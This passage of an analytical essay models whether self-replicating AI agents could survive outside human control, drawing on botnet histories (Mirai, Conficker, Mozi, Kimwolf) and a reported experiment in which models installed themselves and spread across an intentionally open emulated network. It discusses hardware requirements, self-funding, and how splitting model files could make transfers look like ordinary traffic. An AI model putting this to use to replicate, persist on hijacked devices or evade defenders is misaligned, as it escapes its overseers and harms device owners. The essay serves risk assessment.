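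A copy that runs for weeks on damaged instructions without replicating still occupies a host, but it counts as a failure in *s*. Defenders may also learn from an alarm on one machine what to look for on others, so one copy's mistake can raise the removal rate for all of them. Longer tasks give every kind of error more chances to occur, so a short test may overestimate the success rate on longer ones.

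A test that reports only the share of tasks an agent completes doesn't separate these cases. Two agents that both succeed 37 percent of the time could have very different prospects if one usually fails quietly and the other usually breaks the machine it runs on. To estimate R, researchers would have to record what each failure did to the copy that failed.

### Agents that pay their own way

Agents that pay for computing also have to meet the solvency condition that Qu and colleagues set out: income must cover running cost. But a population whose copies only just cover their own costs can't replace the ones it loses, because starting a new copy also takes money. If agents buy all their hosts out of their own earnings, the population can replace its losses only if

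(daily income − daily running cost) / m ≥ cost of one working copy.

The left side is what an average copy saves over its lifetime. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a copy earns $6 a day, spends $5 and lasts 100 days, so it saves $100. If each attempt to start a new copy costs $30 and half of the attempts fail, a working copy costs $60, and each copy can pay for about 1.7 successors. If its income falls to $5.50 a day, it can pay for only about 0.8, so the population dies out even though every copy still covers its own expenses. Trials that measure what agents earn and spend could replace these figures with real ones.

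*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) simulated a group of servers that paid their own rent and started new servers according to fixed financial rules. With €10,000 and no income, the group grew to 33 servers and ran out of money on day 153. With a simulated income, it stayed between 40 and 80 servers over 510 days, while 268 servers started and 190 stopped. Fixed rules were enough to manage the money, but the simulation supplied the income, so the result doesn't show that software could earn it.

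The simulation also let the servers' financial caution vary from parent to offspring. Dogariu and Pouwelse expected the more cautious lines to survive better when income paused, but that advantage did not appear. The less cautious lines, which replicated faster when income was high, did better. Variation and selection changed the population without making it better prepared for bad times.

Agents that steal computing power do not have to meet the solvency condition. Guan and colleagues built a worm that runs its model on the machines it takes over, and they estimate that each additional infection costs the attacker nothing. But the removal rate rises if slow computers or high electricity bills lead owners to investigate.

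### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that a population never runs short of targets. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes an attack that spreads from one AI agent to another. The attack's reproduction number fell below 1 as fewer uninfected agents remained. What happens next depends on whether machines can be infected again.

If a cleaned machine is as vulnerable as before, the population levels off when a fraction 1/R of the vulnerable machines are free of the agent. With an R of 2.2, the agent would hold about 55 percent of the vulnerable machines. If cleaning permanently fixes the vulnerability, the population runs out of machines to take and disappears, unless new vulnerable ones come online quickly enough.

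*Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues, 2022) assumes that machines cannot be reinfected. This suits WannaCry, the worm studied in the paper, but an agent might return to a cleaned machine by another route. Over several years, returning this way could be the greatest benefit of adaptability, and R at the start of an outbreak doesn't measure it.

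Chernikova and colleagues also begin by assuming that every machine can reach every other, which is reasonable inside a local network. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* points out that on the wider internet, the reproduction number could differ for every machine. Assuming a constant rate of attempts is another simplification. In 15 records of WannaCry's activity, Chernikova and colleagues found that infected machines paused for irregular periods, and a model with a dormant state fitted the records better than simpler models.

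The formula also overestimates R for slow agents, because a copy may be removed partway through an attempt. If each attempt takes exactly two days, R is about 2.05 rather than 2.2, and at the higher removal rate it is about 0.39 rather than 0.56. The overestimate is larger when defenders remove copies faster.

An average R can be misleading when copies fail together. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which applies epidemic models to misbehaviour among agents, notes that shared prompts and common model versions can cluster failures. Suppose R is 2.7 for all copies in half of all generations and 0.3 for all copies in the other half. The average is 1.5, which suggests growth, but one good and one bad generation together multiply the population by 0.81, so it shrinks over time. Guan and colleagues' worm has a similar shared dependency, because copies on weak machines rely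 on a model on a stronger one.

The model also holds defenders' behaviour constant. Sellke and colleagues describe an older worm model, by Zou and colleagues, in which people patch vulnerable machines and clean infected ones during an outbreak, so *f* falls while *m* rises. Ganesh and colleagues treat the contest as a game, in which the worm's best rate of attempts depends on the defenders' rule for quarantining machines, and vice versa. They found that machines could limit the spread further by sharing information about suspicious activity.

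Crawley and Tanaka suggest letting the loss rate rise with population size, because larger populations may be easier to detect. The agent in the worked example stops growing when people remove 11 percent of its copies a day. If defenders ignore small populations and pursue large ones, its population would settle near the size at which they remove 11 percent a day. Agents that depend on one another to succeed may need a larger population than that, in which case any population large enough to work would lose copies faster than it could replace them.

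## What the record of past botnets shows

Records of past botnets give real values for some of the quantities in the model, such as how long an infection lasts. We can also use them to test an assumption behind much of the sceptics' case, that botnets persist because their programs are tiny and simple and take little computing power to run.

Infected devices are hard to count because researchers can usually see only network addresses. An internet provider may give a device a new address every day, or put many devices behind a single one. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al.) reports probes from 55.4 million addresses over seven months, but estimates that Mirai never held more than about 600,000 devices at once. Any figure for a botnet's size therefore depends heavily on what the researchers counted and over what period.

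### Mirai and reinfection

Mirai got into cameras, video recorders and routers by trying a short list of factory-set passwords. It probed addresses at random, so some of its probes reached a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million monitored addresses. A quirk in the probes distinguished them from other traffic. Antonakakis and colleagues counted the devices probing at the start of each hour, to avoid counting a device again whenever its address changed.

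"Understanding the Mirai Botnet" reports that Mirai infected about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, in August 2016. The botnet held between 200,000 and 300,000 devices in September, peaked at 600,000 at the end of November, and fell to roughly 100,000 by late February 2017.

A Mirai infection did not survive a reboot, so an owner could clear a camera by unplugging it. But the camera still had the same password when it came back on, and another infected device could soon find and reinfect it. Mirai persisted because it kept replacing the copies it lost.

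Devices infected with Mirai could not spread it on their own. When one found a vulnerable device, it reported the find to a server, and a separate program run by the operator then installed Mirai on the vulnerable device. If the operators had abandoned those servers, the population would have shrunk with every reboot, because rebooting a device removed Mirai.

People also kept changing Mirai. In the weeks before its source code appeared online on 30 September 2016, its developers added passwords for it to try, changed how devices found the control servers and made it remove rival programs from the devices it entered. By the time of the release, 24 versions had reached a public malware collection. Other people then started their own versions, and researchers identified 33 separate groups of control servers. Some of these operators attacked one another, and 47 of the 484 addresses used by control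 servers were targets of Mirai attacks.

Infections peaked in November, after somebody modified the malware to infect another kind of router. Deutsche Telekom, whose customers had many of the affected routers, soon sent out a patch automatically, and infections in the newly affected European networks fell back within about two weeks. Between September and February, the number of infected devices fell by 98.5 percent at Telefónica Colombia but rose on a few other networks. Antonakakis and colleagues suspect that certain network operators took action. They couldn't confirm this, but it would explain why similar programs did so much worse on some networks than on others.

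Programmers are still reusing Mirai ten years later. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes a botnet built on Mirai's framework that makes devices relay other people's internet traffic. The name "Mirai" covers a long line of programs by different people, and individual versions can fade quickly. The original botnet led the others in September and early October 2016 but had lost its lead by mid-October.

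### Conficker after its authors lost control

Conficker, a worm that infected Windows computers, appeared in November 2008. It used a weakness that Microsoft had just patched, but a third of computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. In late December 2008, its creators released a second version that could also spread through USB sticks and through shared folders with weak passwords (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, 2015).

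Computers infected with Conficker looked for instructions at a list of web addresses that changed every day. In early 2009 a group of companies and researchers, the Conficker Working Group, began registering or blocking those addresses before Conficker's authors could use them. The group made two mistakes in March, and each time the authors reached part of the botnet with a new version. In April they used the botnet to sell fake antivirus software, which close to a million people bought. They gradually abandoned the botnet after that, and in 2011 police in several countries arrested people connected with the scheme.

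Some of the addresses led to a sinkhole, a set of servers that record each infected machine that contacts them. Asghari and colleagues analysed sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014. They used the average number of distinct IP addresses per hour, because a weekly total would have overcounted infected machines in countries such as Germany, where many IP addresses change daily. An hourly count misses computers that are switched off, but it is suitable for measuring how fast a population grows or shrinks.

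Conficker kept growing until about the end of 2010, long after Microsoft had released the patches and its creators had lost control of most of the botnet. It then shrank by a fairly constant percentage each year. The median decline across 62 countries was 37 percent a year, a rate that halves the number of infections in about a year and a half. Nearly a million machines remained infected six years after the outbreak. Almost seven years after the outbreak, DomainTools' *Farsight TXT Record* still reported more than 700,000 infected addresses calling in, though the number of machines behind them could have been higher or lower.

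The 37 percent is a net figure, because cleaned computers could catch Conficker again. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others cleaned their machines, only for the machines to be reinfected soon after.

Several countries had set up national centres to warn owners of infected computers and help them remove the infection. Asghari and colleagues compared these countries with the rest and found that the centres had no visible effect on how fast Conficker infections declined. After adjusting for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows, they found that a country's general level of computing development and its use of unlicensed software together accounted for 78 percent of the variation in peak infections. People with unlicensed copies often switch off automatic updates for fear of losing access.

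In many countries, Conficker infections also declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the main systems it could infect. The infected computers were apparently ones that owners were slow to replace. These comparisons are at the country level, so they can't show why any particular computer stayed infected.

Conficker survived partly because its code blocked security updates and antivirus programs, which made it harder to remove. But nobody improved it after 2009. For the next five years it closely resembled a wild population of AI agents, except that its members could not adapt.

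### Hajime and Mozi

The people behind Conficker and Mirai depended on servers that defenders could seize or block. In a peer-to-peer botnet, infected devices instead pass files and instructions to one another. Hajime and Mozi were peer-to-peer botnets that ran on routers, cameras and similar devices. Hajime still had an active operator when researchers measured it, but Mozi had apparently lost its operator.

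Each Hajime infection creates its own cryptographic key. *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* (Herwig, Harvey and colleagues) used these keys to count infections without relying on addresses. It recorded more than 10.5 million keys in four months of 2018, but only about 40,000 infections were usually active at a time. Devices received new keys when they were reinfected or the operator updated the core program. The median infection lasted about five hours.

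Hajime's operator released no updates between the end of October 2017 and the middle of March 2018. The botnet held steady at around 40,000 active infections from late January, when the counts began, so for those weeks at least it was replacing its losses with unchanged code. On 24 March the operator added a way to infect a common make of router, and within two days the number of active infections more than doubled to about 93,000. It reached nearly 96,000 in May, 31 hours after the operator added a way to infect another type of router, but by the end of that month it was back at about 42,000.

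Human adaptation therefore worked quickly, but the gains didn't last. The reason isn't clear from the counts. Owners or providers may have patched the routers, and other botnets may have taken some of them.

It is also unclear why individual infections were so short. Herwig and colleagues considered frequent reboots the likely cause, but infections were shorter in the United States than in India or Brazil. Earlier research had found that home routers restart about once a day in developing countries and once a month in developed ones, so if reboots were the cause, infections should have lasted longer in the United States.

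Mozi appeared in 2019. Every device it infects stores the program and can pass it to the next one, so unlike Mirai it doesn't need an operator to install new copies. In late 2023 somebody sent out an update that removed Mozi from infected devices. Its creators or the Chinese authorities may have sent it, and many people described this as a complete takedown.

*MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, measured how much of the Mozi botnet remained after the removal update. During 2025 they ran decoy addresses that answered Mozi's probes, and for about four months they also queried infected devices for their lists of other members. They found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day. Earlier studies had reported 10,000 to 20,000 in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022. Because the methods differed, the comparison can't show how many infections the update cleared, but the update clearly did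 not end the botnet.

The surviving Mozi devices were running old code. Mohammed and colleagues collected samples for ten months and found the same five versions throughout. The instructions passing between devices didn't change either, and the most common ones still directed devices to report to a website that was offline. The newest weakness that Mozi exploited dated from 2022.

The average Mozi infection lasted 49 hours, and the median about ten. At that average, a population of 12,500 needs roughly 6,000 new infections a day to stay the same size. The real number may be lower, because researchers can time an infection only while they see it active and so may underestimate how long it lasts. Even so, Mozi must have been replacing a large part of its population every day with nobody in charge.

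Mozi could do this only if many vulnerable devices remained. In September 2025 the number of infected addresses at one internet provider in Pakistan rose from 4 to 1,014. The researchers found no sign that reassigned addresses had caused the increase. They suspect that somebody had connected a batch of old devices with weaknesses that Mozi could already exploit, but they did not identify the devices.

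A small number of long-lasting infections also helped keep Mozi connected. The researchers found 83 devices that stayed active for the whole period in which they collected membership lists. These were only 0.02 percent of the network, but 71 percent of the other devices had listed at least one of them. If defenders could clean them, the rest might have trouble finding one another, so Mozi might not survive a targeted attack even though it survived without an operator.

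### Kimwolf and the people behind it

Kimwolf has been active since at least August 2025 and runs mainly on unofficial Android television boxes. Synthient, a company that tracks proxy services, estimated that it had infected more than two million devices, according to The Hacker News' *Kimwolf Android Botnet Infects Over 2 Million Devices via Exposed ADB* (2026). Synthient saw about 12 million addresses a week. XLab, a Chinese security company's research group, had estimated 1.8 million devices, according to Clubic's *Kimwolf, le botnet qui cible votre TV, mais aussi votre box internet*.

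Many of these boxes come with proxy software, which lets strangers send traffic through a home's internet connection. Krebs on Security's *Who Benefited from the Aisuru and Kimwolf Botnets?* (2026) says Kimwolf targeted such software on more than a thousand models. Synthient suspects some boxes are already infected when customers buy them. Manufacturers and sellers may therefore be supplying the botnet with new hosts faster than owners could clean the old ones.

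Kimwolf is also a business. Its operators sell access to its connections, take payment to install apps, and rent out its capacity to flood websites with traffic. The Hacker News reports a price of $1,400 a month for unlimited use of the connections. People do all the resource-seeking, and the boxes carry out their instructions.

The same people had earlier run a botnet called Aisuru, according to XLab. Clubic reports that they apparently rebuilt it as Kimwolf to escape detection. They have had to make further changes since, because other companies and the authorities have repeatedly interfered with the botnet:

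- On 10 December 2025 a hosting company in Utah received a notice that one of its customers was using its servers for Kimwolf. Its co-founder told Krebs on Security that it dealt with the problem immediately.
- On 12 December, after several takedowns, the operators moved the directory that devices use to find their servers to a decentralised system that is much harder to shut down.
- On 27 December a large proxy company in China closed a gap that Kimwolf had been using to reach devices inside people's homes.
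- In March 2026 the authorities seized the botnet's infrastructure, and in May they arrested a suspect.

By the time of the seizure, the operators had replaced the version that the authorities were pursuing. Bada (2026), in *Boîtiers Android TV*, reports that version 7 had been running since February. In August the security company Palo Alto Networks was still warning about Kimwolf, which was still running but may have shrunk. The January estimates of its size are too old to show whether it had.

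These measures targeted servers and suppliers, and left the infected boxes in people's homes. Techzine's *Kimwolf botnet affects 2 million Android devices* advises owners to wipe or destroy them, but few people are likely to do that to a television box that still works.

### What the code did and what people did

| Botnet | What the code did on its own | What people did | Survival without updates? |
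|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai | Searched for vulnerable devices and reported them | Installed new copies, wrote variants, added targets | Not shown |
| Conficker | Spread, and blocked security updates | Released several versions up to April 2009 | Yes, from 2009 to 2014 |
| Hajime | Spread and shared files between devices | Added routers in March and May 2018 | Yes, but only for a few months |
| Mozi | Spread, stored and passed on its own program | Nothing new that researchers could detect in 2025 | Yes, throughout 2025 |
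| Kimwolf | Relayed traffic and carried out attacks | Rewrote it, moved servers, found customers | Not shown |

Conficker and Mozi are the clearest evidence that a population can last without adapting. Conficker declined slowly over years, while Mozi stayed about the same size. This may be because Conficker needed versions of Windows that people were gradually giving up, whereas Mozi may still be gaining hosts whenever somebody connects an outdated router.

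People adapted Mirai and Kimwolf, mostly through fairly ordinary work such as adding a password, renting another server or changing an address. A wild agent population would have to do this work itself, without the customers and colleagues who could tell Kimwolf's operators that something had gone wrong.

### The botnets that nobody remembers

These five botnets are well documented because they became large, lasted a long time or both. This creates survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by its survivors. Suppose people release 1,000 simple programs and ten complicated ones, and five of the simple ones and one of the complicated ones last for years. The complicated programs survived at a higher rate, 10 percent compared with 0.5 percent, but someone who looked only at the survivors could think simplicity was an advantage, because five of the six are simple.

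Most simple worms probably vanished early. To find out how many did, researchers would need a list that included programs that infected a dozen machines and then stopped. People seldom notice such programs, so a complete list may be impossible.

The 33 groups of Mirai servers partly avoid this problem, because they all used versions of the same program and include some failures. Antonakakis and colleagues estimated the groups' relative sizes from how often devices at one large American internet provider looked up their servers. The largest group by this measure showed no sign of having changed its program, while the third-largest had added several new features. Another group changed its list of passwords very rapidly but ranked only 19th.

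Frequent changes evidently did not guarantee success, and a group could do well without them. The sample is small, though, and a single American provider gives a poor view of a botnet whose devices were mostly in South America and Asia. The researchers traced the groups from programs that had reached decoy devices or a malware collection, so the sample would also miss the least successful versions, which died before reaching either.

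Because of survivorship bias, the record of past botnets can't show that simple programs usually survive, or that they survive more often than complicated ones. But Conficker and Mozi are well-measured cases of fixed programs surviving for years without an operator, and one such case is enough to show that this is possible.

### Simplicity, neglected devices or operators

"Tiny, cheap and simple" combines several properties that the survivors don't all share. Only Mirai was simple in design. Conficker had elaborate defences and several ways to spread, Hajime has separate modules for five types of processor, and Kimwolf checks a digital signature before it executes a command. But all of these programs use few of their hosts' resources, and none of them needs to reason. Most Mirai devices, for example, sent out probes at an estimated rate of less than 250 bytes per second, which few owners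 would notice.

Low demands let a program live on neglected devices, but how well people maintained their devices better explains why some populations collapsed while others lasted. Mirai lost its new European hosts soon after providers patched them, and kept many of those that nobody patched. Conficker was most common where people used unlicensed software, and it lingered on computers that owners were slow to replace. Machines with one infection were also more likely to have another. About 15 percent of the addresses in another botnet, GameoverZeus, also appeared in Conficker's records over the same six weeks. Shared and changing addresses may inflate that figure, but a day-by-day comparison still gave 6 percent, even though both botnets occupied only a tiny share of the world's connections.

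Operators matter most for a botnet's growth, income and recovery. Hajime doubled in size when its operator added a new target, and Kimwolf's operators kept it running through a series of takedowns. But Conficker and Mozi lasted for years after their operators stopped maintaining them, so the best explanation for survival alone is a supply of neglected devices and a program that is light enough to run on them and can spread without help.

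The botnet record weakens the argument that a population must be adaptable to last. It also gives only limited support to the sceptics, who expect agents to die out because they cost more than botnets. Agents could also run on neglected devices, but a single television box is poorly suited to running a model, regardless of how much computing power two million of them have together.

Short infections would also make it harder for an agent population to survive. Mozi's infections lasted only 49 hours on average, but it copies itself quickly enough to replace its losses. The agent in the worked example takes over about 0.11 new hosts a day. If its copies also lasted 49 hours on average, each would take over about 0.23 new hosts before its removal, and the population would soon disappear. The agent would have to spread more than four times as fast just to replace its losses.

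Conficker's hosts would suit a slow agent better. They were ordinary computers, which are closer to the hardware a model needs, and many stayed infected for years, which would give the agent time to copy itself. But a model would slow the computers down, so victims would have more reason to notice it than they had to notice Conficker.

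## Experiments on what agents cost to run and whether they can pay

In their October 2026 post for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman measured how fast a model runs on the kind of neglected device that botnets have run on. They bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes at about $55 each, connected them in a local network, and divided one copy of Gemma4-26B-A4B, a model with about 26 billion parameters, among them. According to Tom's Hardware, the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, so about $825 worth of equipment produced about 18 words a minute, which is slower than most people type.

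An agent has to write a lot of text to install itself on a new machine, including every plan, command and correction. Zhou and Freeman estimated how long this would take from the speed of the machines and the number of tokens that models had used in set-up tests. Gemma would need an estimated 71 to 150 hours to get a model running on a new host, and Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion parameters, would need 28 to 51 hours. Conventional malware can start working within seconds if the target is what its maker expected.

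The delay comes mostly from the hardware. If Gemma produced text nonstop at 0.39 tokens a second, it would generate roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens in 71 to 150 hours. A good desktop computer can produce 50 tokens a second, which would cut the same work to about 30 to 70 minutes.

### Paying in time

Rob T. Lee argued that the cost of computing limits agents in a way that it never limited botnets. An agent on hijacked computers doesn't pay for computing, but it works so slowly that it may lose those computers before it has made one new copy of itself.

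Suppose that a copy occupies 15 boxes, stops when it loses any one of them, and works on one new copy at a time. On average, a group of 15 loses its first member in a fifteenth of the time that a single box stays infected. If set-up takes 71 hours and every attempt succeeds, the average box must therefore stay infected for 15 × 71 hours, or 44 days, for the population to replace its losses (a reproduction number of 1). If set-up takes 150 hours, it must stay infected for 94 days. Both figures double if half of the attempts fail, and neither includes the time needed to find and break into 15 new boxes.

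Mozi's infections lasted 49 hours on average. Television boxes may stay infected for longer, since few owners would wipe one that still works. A copy could also keep spare boxes in case it lost some, but it would then have to find more hosts.

The boxes in the experiment also had more memory than many cheap ones. Each had four gigabytes, which Tom's Hardware calls a relative luxury for such devices. With half as much memory per box, a copy would need about twice as many boxes and would lose one about twice as often.

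A hybrid agent could avoid most of the delay because it seldom calls its model. If one installation in 20 needed the model and the rest took almost no time, the average set-up time would fall from 71 hours to about three and a half. A box would then have to stay infected for only 53 hours, which is close to the figure for Mozi. This agent would be much more like an ordinary worm, and would have little use for its adaptability until conditions changed.

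### Unfamiliar machines and inherited notes

Zhou and Freeman also tested whether a small model could set up inference on machines that nobody had prepared it for. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware, including small Nvidia circuit boards, Apple computers, a PC with a gaming graphics card, and data-centre chips from Google and AMD.

This is the study's best evidence for adaptability. A botnet's operator would normally have to prepare separate versions of a program for hardware this varied. But the test covered only installing software on machines the agent could already use, and breaking into an unfamiliar machine is a different skill. Most of the hardware was also far more powerful than a television box.

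A model can work on eight types of hardware and still fail often. In another experiment, Qwen3.5-9B began with a success rate of 45 percent. Later copies read notes left by earlier ones, and Digital Trends reports that the success rate reached 84 percent by the fifth generation. The Bulgarian newspaper report *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса*, from 24 Chasa, puts the improved rate at 61 to 84 percent, so 84 percent seems to be the best result rather than a typical one.

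The range matters because the reproduction number rises in proportion to the success rate. If a population has a reproduction number of 0.6 when 45 percent of its attempts succeed, raising the success rate to 61 percent would increase the number to about 0.8, and the population would still die out. At 84 percent, the number would be about 1.1 and the population would grow. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because setting up inference is only one of the steps in taking over a host.

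Michael Bailey told Engadget that passing notes was the closest Anthropic came to the retraining he thinks an AI botnet would need. But notes may be enough for survival, because Qwen3.5-9B got better at a task that a replicator must be able to do without any change to its weights.

Notes might also save time, because a copy that inherits a working procedure for a common television box can repeat it instead of working it out again. That would bring the population closer to the hybrid. The procedure is less likely to help with a device that no earlier copy has encountered. Five generations is also a short history for a population that would have to last for years.

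### The network test

Unlike the experiments above, Zhou and Freeman's required a model to spread. They set up eight machines in Google's cloud that imitated Android devices and left each one accessible without a password. They then started an agent on this network and told it to move from machine to machine, setting up inference on each.

GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other openly available model tested could complete the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. The smaller models could query a larger model for help, but according to Tom's Hardware they could not make meaningful use of this option. This is a problem for designs in which a weak model runs on each host and calls a stronger one when it gets stuck, because the weak model has to detect that it is stuck and explain why.

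The test is weak evidence of how many real devices GLM-5.2 could enter, because the openings were deliberate and nobody was defending the network. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a hostile commentary on the study, quotes Anthropic's description of the set-up as an "upper bound on real-world success".

GLM-5.2 installed a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each machine, but that model could not have continued the spread on its own. Although Anthropic warns that a replicator would have no central point to shut off, switching off GLM-5.2's own server would have stopped the spread in Anthropic's test.

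Moving GLM-5.2 onto the devices would remove the central point but make the population more fragile. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model would fill the memory of 93 of the television boxes. A copy spread over 93 boxes would lose a box about six times as often as a copy spread over 15.

### Two million devices and forty processors

Zhou and Freeman estimated how much computing a botnet as large as Kimwolf could supply if its devices ran models. Two million devices in groups of 15 would make about 133,000 groups, each running one copy of Gemma. At 0.39 tokens a second per group, they would produce about 52,000 tokens a second in total. Anthropic equates this with the output of roughly 40 H100s, which are Nvidia processors used in data centres to run AI models.

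Forty H100s fit into five ordinary AI servers. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour for each H100, the entire fleet of two million television boxes does about $2,900 worth of computing a day, or a seventh of a cent per device. Kimwolf's operators could earn as much from 62 customers at their price of $1,400 a month, so a criminal with such a fleet would have little reason to run models on it.

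The fleet would also waste most of the electricity it took. If running the model added five watts to each box's power draw, the owners would together supply ten megawatts. At 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, each owner would pay about two cents a day for computing worth less than a tenth of that. The agents don't pay for the electricity, so the waste doesn't threaten them directly, and most owners wouldn't notice two cents a day.

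These figures support the sceptics who say that cheap devices are a poor place to run a model. They don't refute Guan and colleagues' claim that their worm has zero cost per infection, because stolen computing can be free and still nearly useless. A population can also survive with little total computing, as long as each copy does enough work to replace itself before it is gone.

Tom's Hardware calls the comparison with H100s "very messy", and some of its assumptions make the fleet look stronger than it would be. The boxes in the experiment exchanged messages almost instantly over a local network, but groups spread over many homes would have to use the internet. If each token required 15 exchanges that took a twentieth of a second each, the speed would fall from 0.39 to about 0.30 tokens a second. The estimate also assumes that every group is complete and working all the time.

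The estimate implies that an H100 produces about 1,300 tokens a second. A processor that serves many requests at once can produce more, in which case the fleet would be equivalent to fewer than 40 H100s.

Other assumptions make the fleet look weaker than it could be. Anthropic points out that a real replicator could use other types of hardware and would not have to put a model on every host. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* mentions newer security cameras and video-conferencing equipment with built-in AI chips. If one in 100 of the two million devices could run Gemma on its own at ten tokens a second, those 20,000 devices would together produce almost four times as many tokens per second as the whole fleet of boxes.

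Data-centre hardware would make an even bigger difference. By Anthropic's conversion, one hijacked server with eight H100s is worth as much as 400,000 television boxes. But such servers are expensive, and their owners are much more likely to notice unauthorised use. An agent that hijacks powerful machines therefore probably runs a greater risk of detection than one that uses weak machines nobody watches.

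### How fast such a fleet could grow

Tom's Hardware argues that infecting two million devices would take around 6,300 agent-years, even at 28 hours each. This counts every device as a separate installation, although the fleet estimate puts 15 devices in each group. More importantly, agent-years measure total work, not how long it would take, because every new copy can help make the next ones.

A population starting from one copy would reach 133,000 after about 17 doublings. This would take about 50 days if one set-up served a whole group and each doubling took 71 hours, or about 106 days if each doubling took 150 hours. Both times are unrealistically short because they assume that no attempt fails and nobody removes a copy. Even so, slow copying would not by itself keep a population small.

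Digital Trends reports that a replicator would double in roughly a day, but Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* quotes Anthropic's post as saying "a doubling time of days". The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026) says Anthropic compared the early spread of such agents to slime mould and fruit flies.

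Slow growth gives defenders more time to notice it. TechRadar reports that Anthropic expects a replicator to face a trade-off between stealth and speed, because infected devices would receive model files of several gigabytes and exchange unusual traffic with other machines. According to Tom's Hardware, these file transfers and traffic would make the activity very easy to detect.

That depends on how the agents divide the model. At half a byte per parameter, Gemma takes up about 13 gigabytes, so each of 15 boxes would receive less than one gigabyte. A television box can use that much in an hour or so of ordinary video streaming. The continual exchange of data between boxes would be more distinctive than the download, but somebody would still have to look for it and act on it.

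### The critics and Anthropic's answers

Bailey told Engadget that getting into the emulated devices was trivial, and that Anthropic had not shown "in a compelling way" that AI could take over the human work of adapting malware to new devices. Anthropic concedes the first point by describing the network result as an upper bound. The second criticism seems too harsh about installation, since a nine-billion-parameter model handled it on eight types of hardware. But Bailey is right that the study didn't show a model breaking into varied devices on its own, which is the harder part of the work.

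Anthropic's own numbers support Ciaran Martin's remark that a small model on cheap televisions is no security crisis, since a fleet of two million boxes has the output of only five servers. Other people are more worried by the hardware test, because a model that can set itself up on many kinds of machine does not have to stay on televisions.

Tom's Hardware sees the main weakness as the post warning about more than the experiments demonstrated. No model both completed the whole sequence and fitted on the devices, and the researchers did not test real security controls. Anthropic accepts much of this in the post.

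Anthropic responds to the economic objection by saying that agents may be "much more willing than human attackers" to put effort into insecure devices, as quoted in The Irish Times. Criminals leave many devices alone because the return doesn't justify their time. An agent has fewer other uses for its time, so it might try devices that no criminal would bother with. But that effort uses computing power, which the boxes lack, and a more willing agent would not finish a 71-hour installation any sooner.

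Some of the public claims also went further than the evidence. Daniel Freeman, the study's co-author, called the idea "kind of sci-fi" on X, but then wrote, "whatever we do, they're coming!" The post about the study is more careful and says that its vision of agents on all kinds of hardware "goes beyond our experiments". The Otago Daily Times' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate* reports that one researcher thought the post made more sense as a hypothetical than as a prediction.

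Engadget suggests the warning may have been partly marketing, since Anthropic filed to go public soon afterwards. Chris Canal thought it more likely that AI companies are worried about one another's recklessness. Neither explanation affects the measurements, which other researchers could check with 15 cheap machines and a model that anyone can download.

### The projection for the end of 2026

Anthropic projects that a model of up to about 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the end of 2026. The research group Epoch AI compiles the index by combining results from many tests into one score for each model. Anthropic chose GLM-5.2's score as the target because that model could complete the network test, and based the projected date on how fast small models have improved in the past.

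News reports have sometimes overstated this. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* says that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year. Digital Trends quotes weaker wording, in which small models would match "this capability level" by then and small weight-based replicators "may be possible soon after".

A general score is also an indirect measure of the ability to replicate. Two models can have the same score even if one is much worse at long, multi-step tasks, and small models might well reach GLM-5.2's score before they reach its reliability. The network test may also require less than GLM-5.2's full ability, in which case a small model could pass it sooner. Only one openly available model has succeeded, so the threshold is hard to locate.

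A higher-scoring model of the same size would still produce about 0.39 tokens a second on these boxes, although it might need fewer tokens to finish the job. If it needed half as many, the set-up time would fall from 71 to 150 hours down to 36 to 75 hours, and an average box would have to stay infected for 22 to 47 days.

Later evidence on the rate of improvement is indirect. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, investigated how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

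If small models had sped up by the same factor from 12 October, they would reach the target in late November instead of at the end of December. But METR's finding is about the most capable models, including some that Anthropic has not released. Small open models come from other developers and may improve at a different rate. Anthropic's historical trend may also already include some of the acceleration. METR's result makes the date look less far-fetched but doesn't confirm it. Rerunning the network test on each new small model, preferably with the obvious openings closed, would check the date directly.

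### What a population of agents could earn

An agent on stolen devices doesn't have to earn anything, so it could spend any income on better computing. TechRadar reports that a replicator could cover its token costs by offering inference through a freelancing service. But at the measured speed, a group of 15 boxes produces only about 34,000 tokens a day, which would earn a little over one cent at an assumed price of 40 cents per million tokens. Customers would also have to wait minutes for a paragraph.

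Finished work could pay better. If a job paid $20 and took 100,000 tokens, or about three days on a television box, an agent that completed one job in four would earn about $1.70 a day. At the 2.5 percent success rate from the Remote Labor Index, it would earn about 17 cents a day. The models that do best on such work are much too large to run on television boxes.

Working for money would also slow the population's growth. An agent that spent half its tokens on paid work would take twice as long to set up each new copy, so the machines it infects would have to stay infected for three to six months for the population to replace its losses. Paid work would be worthwhile only if the money bought something that made up for the delay.

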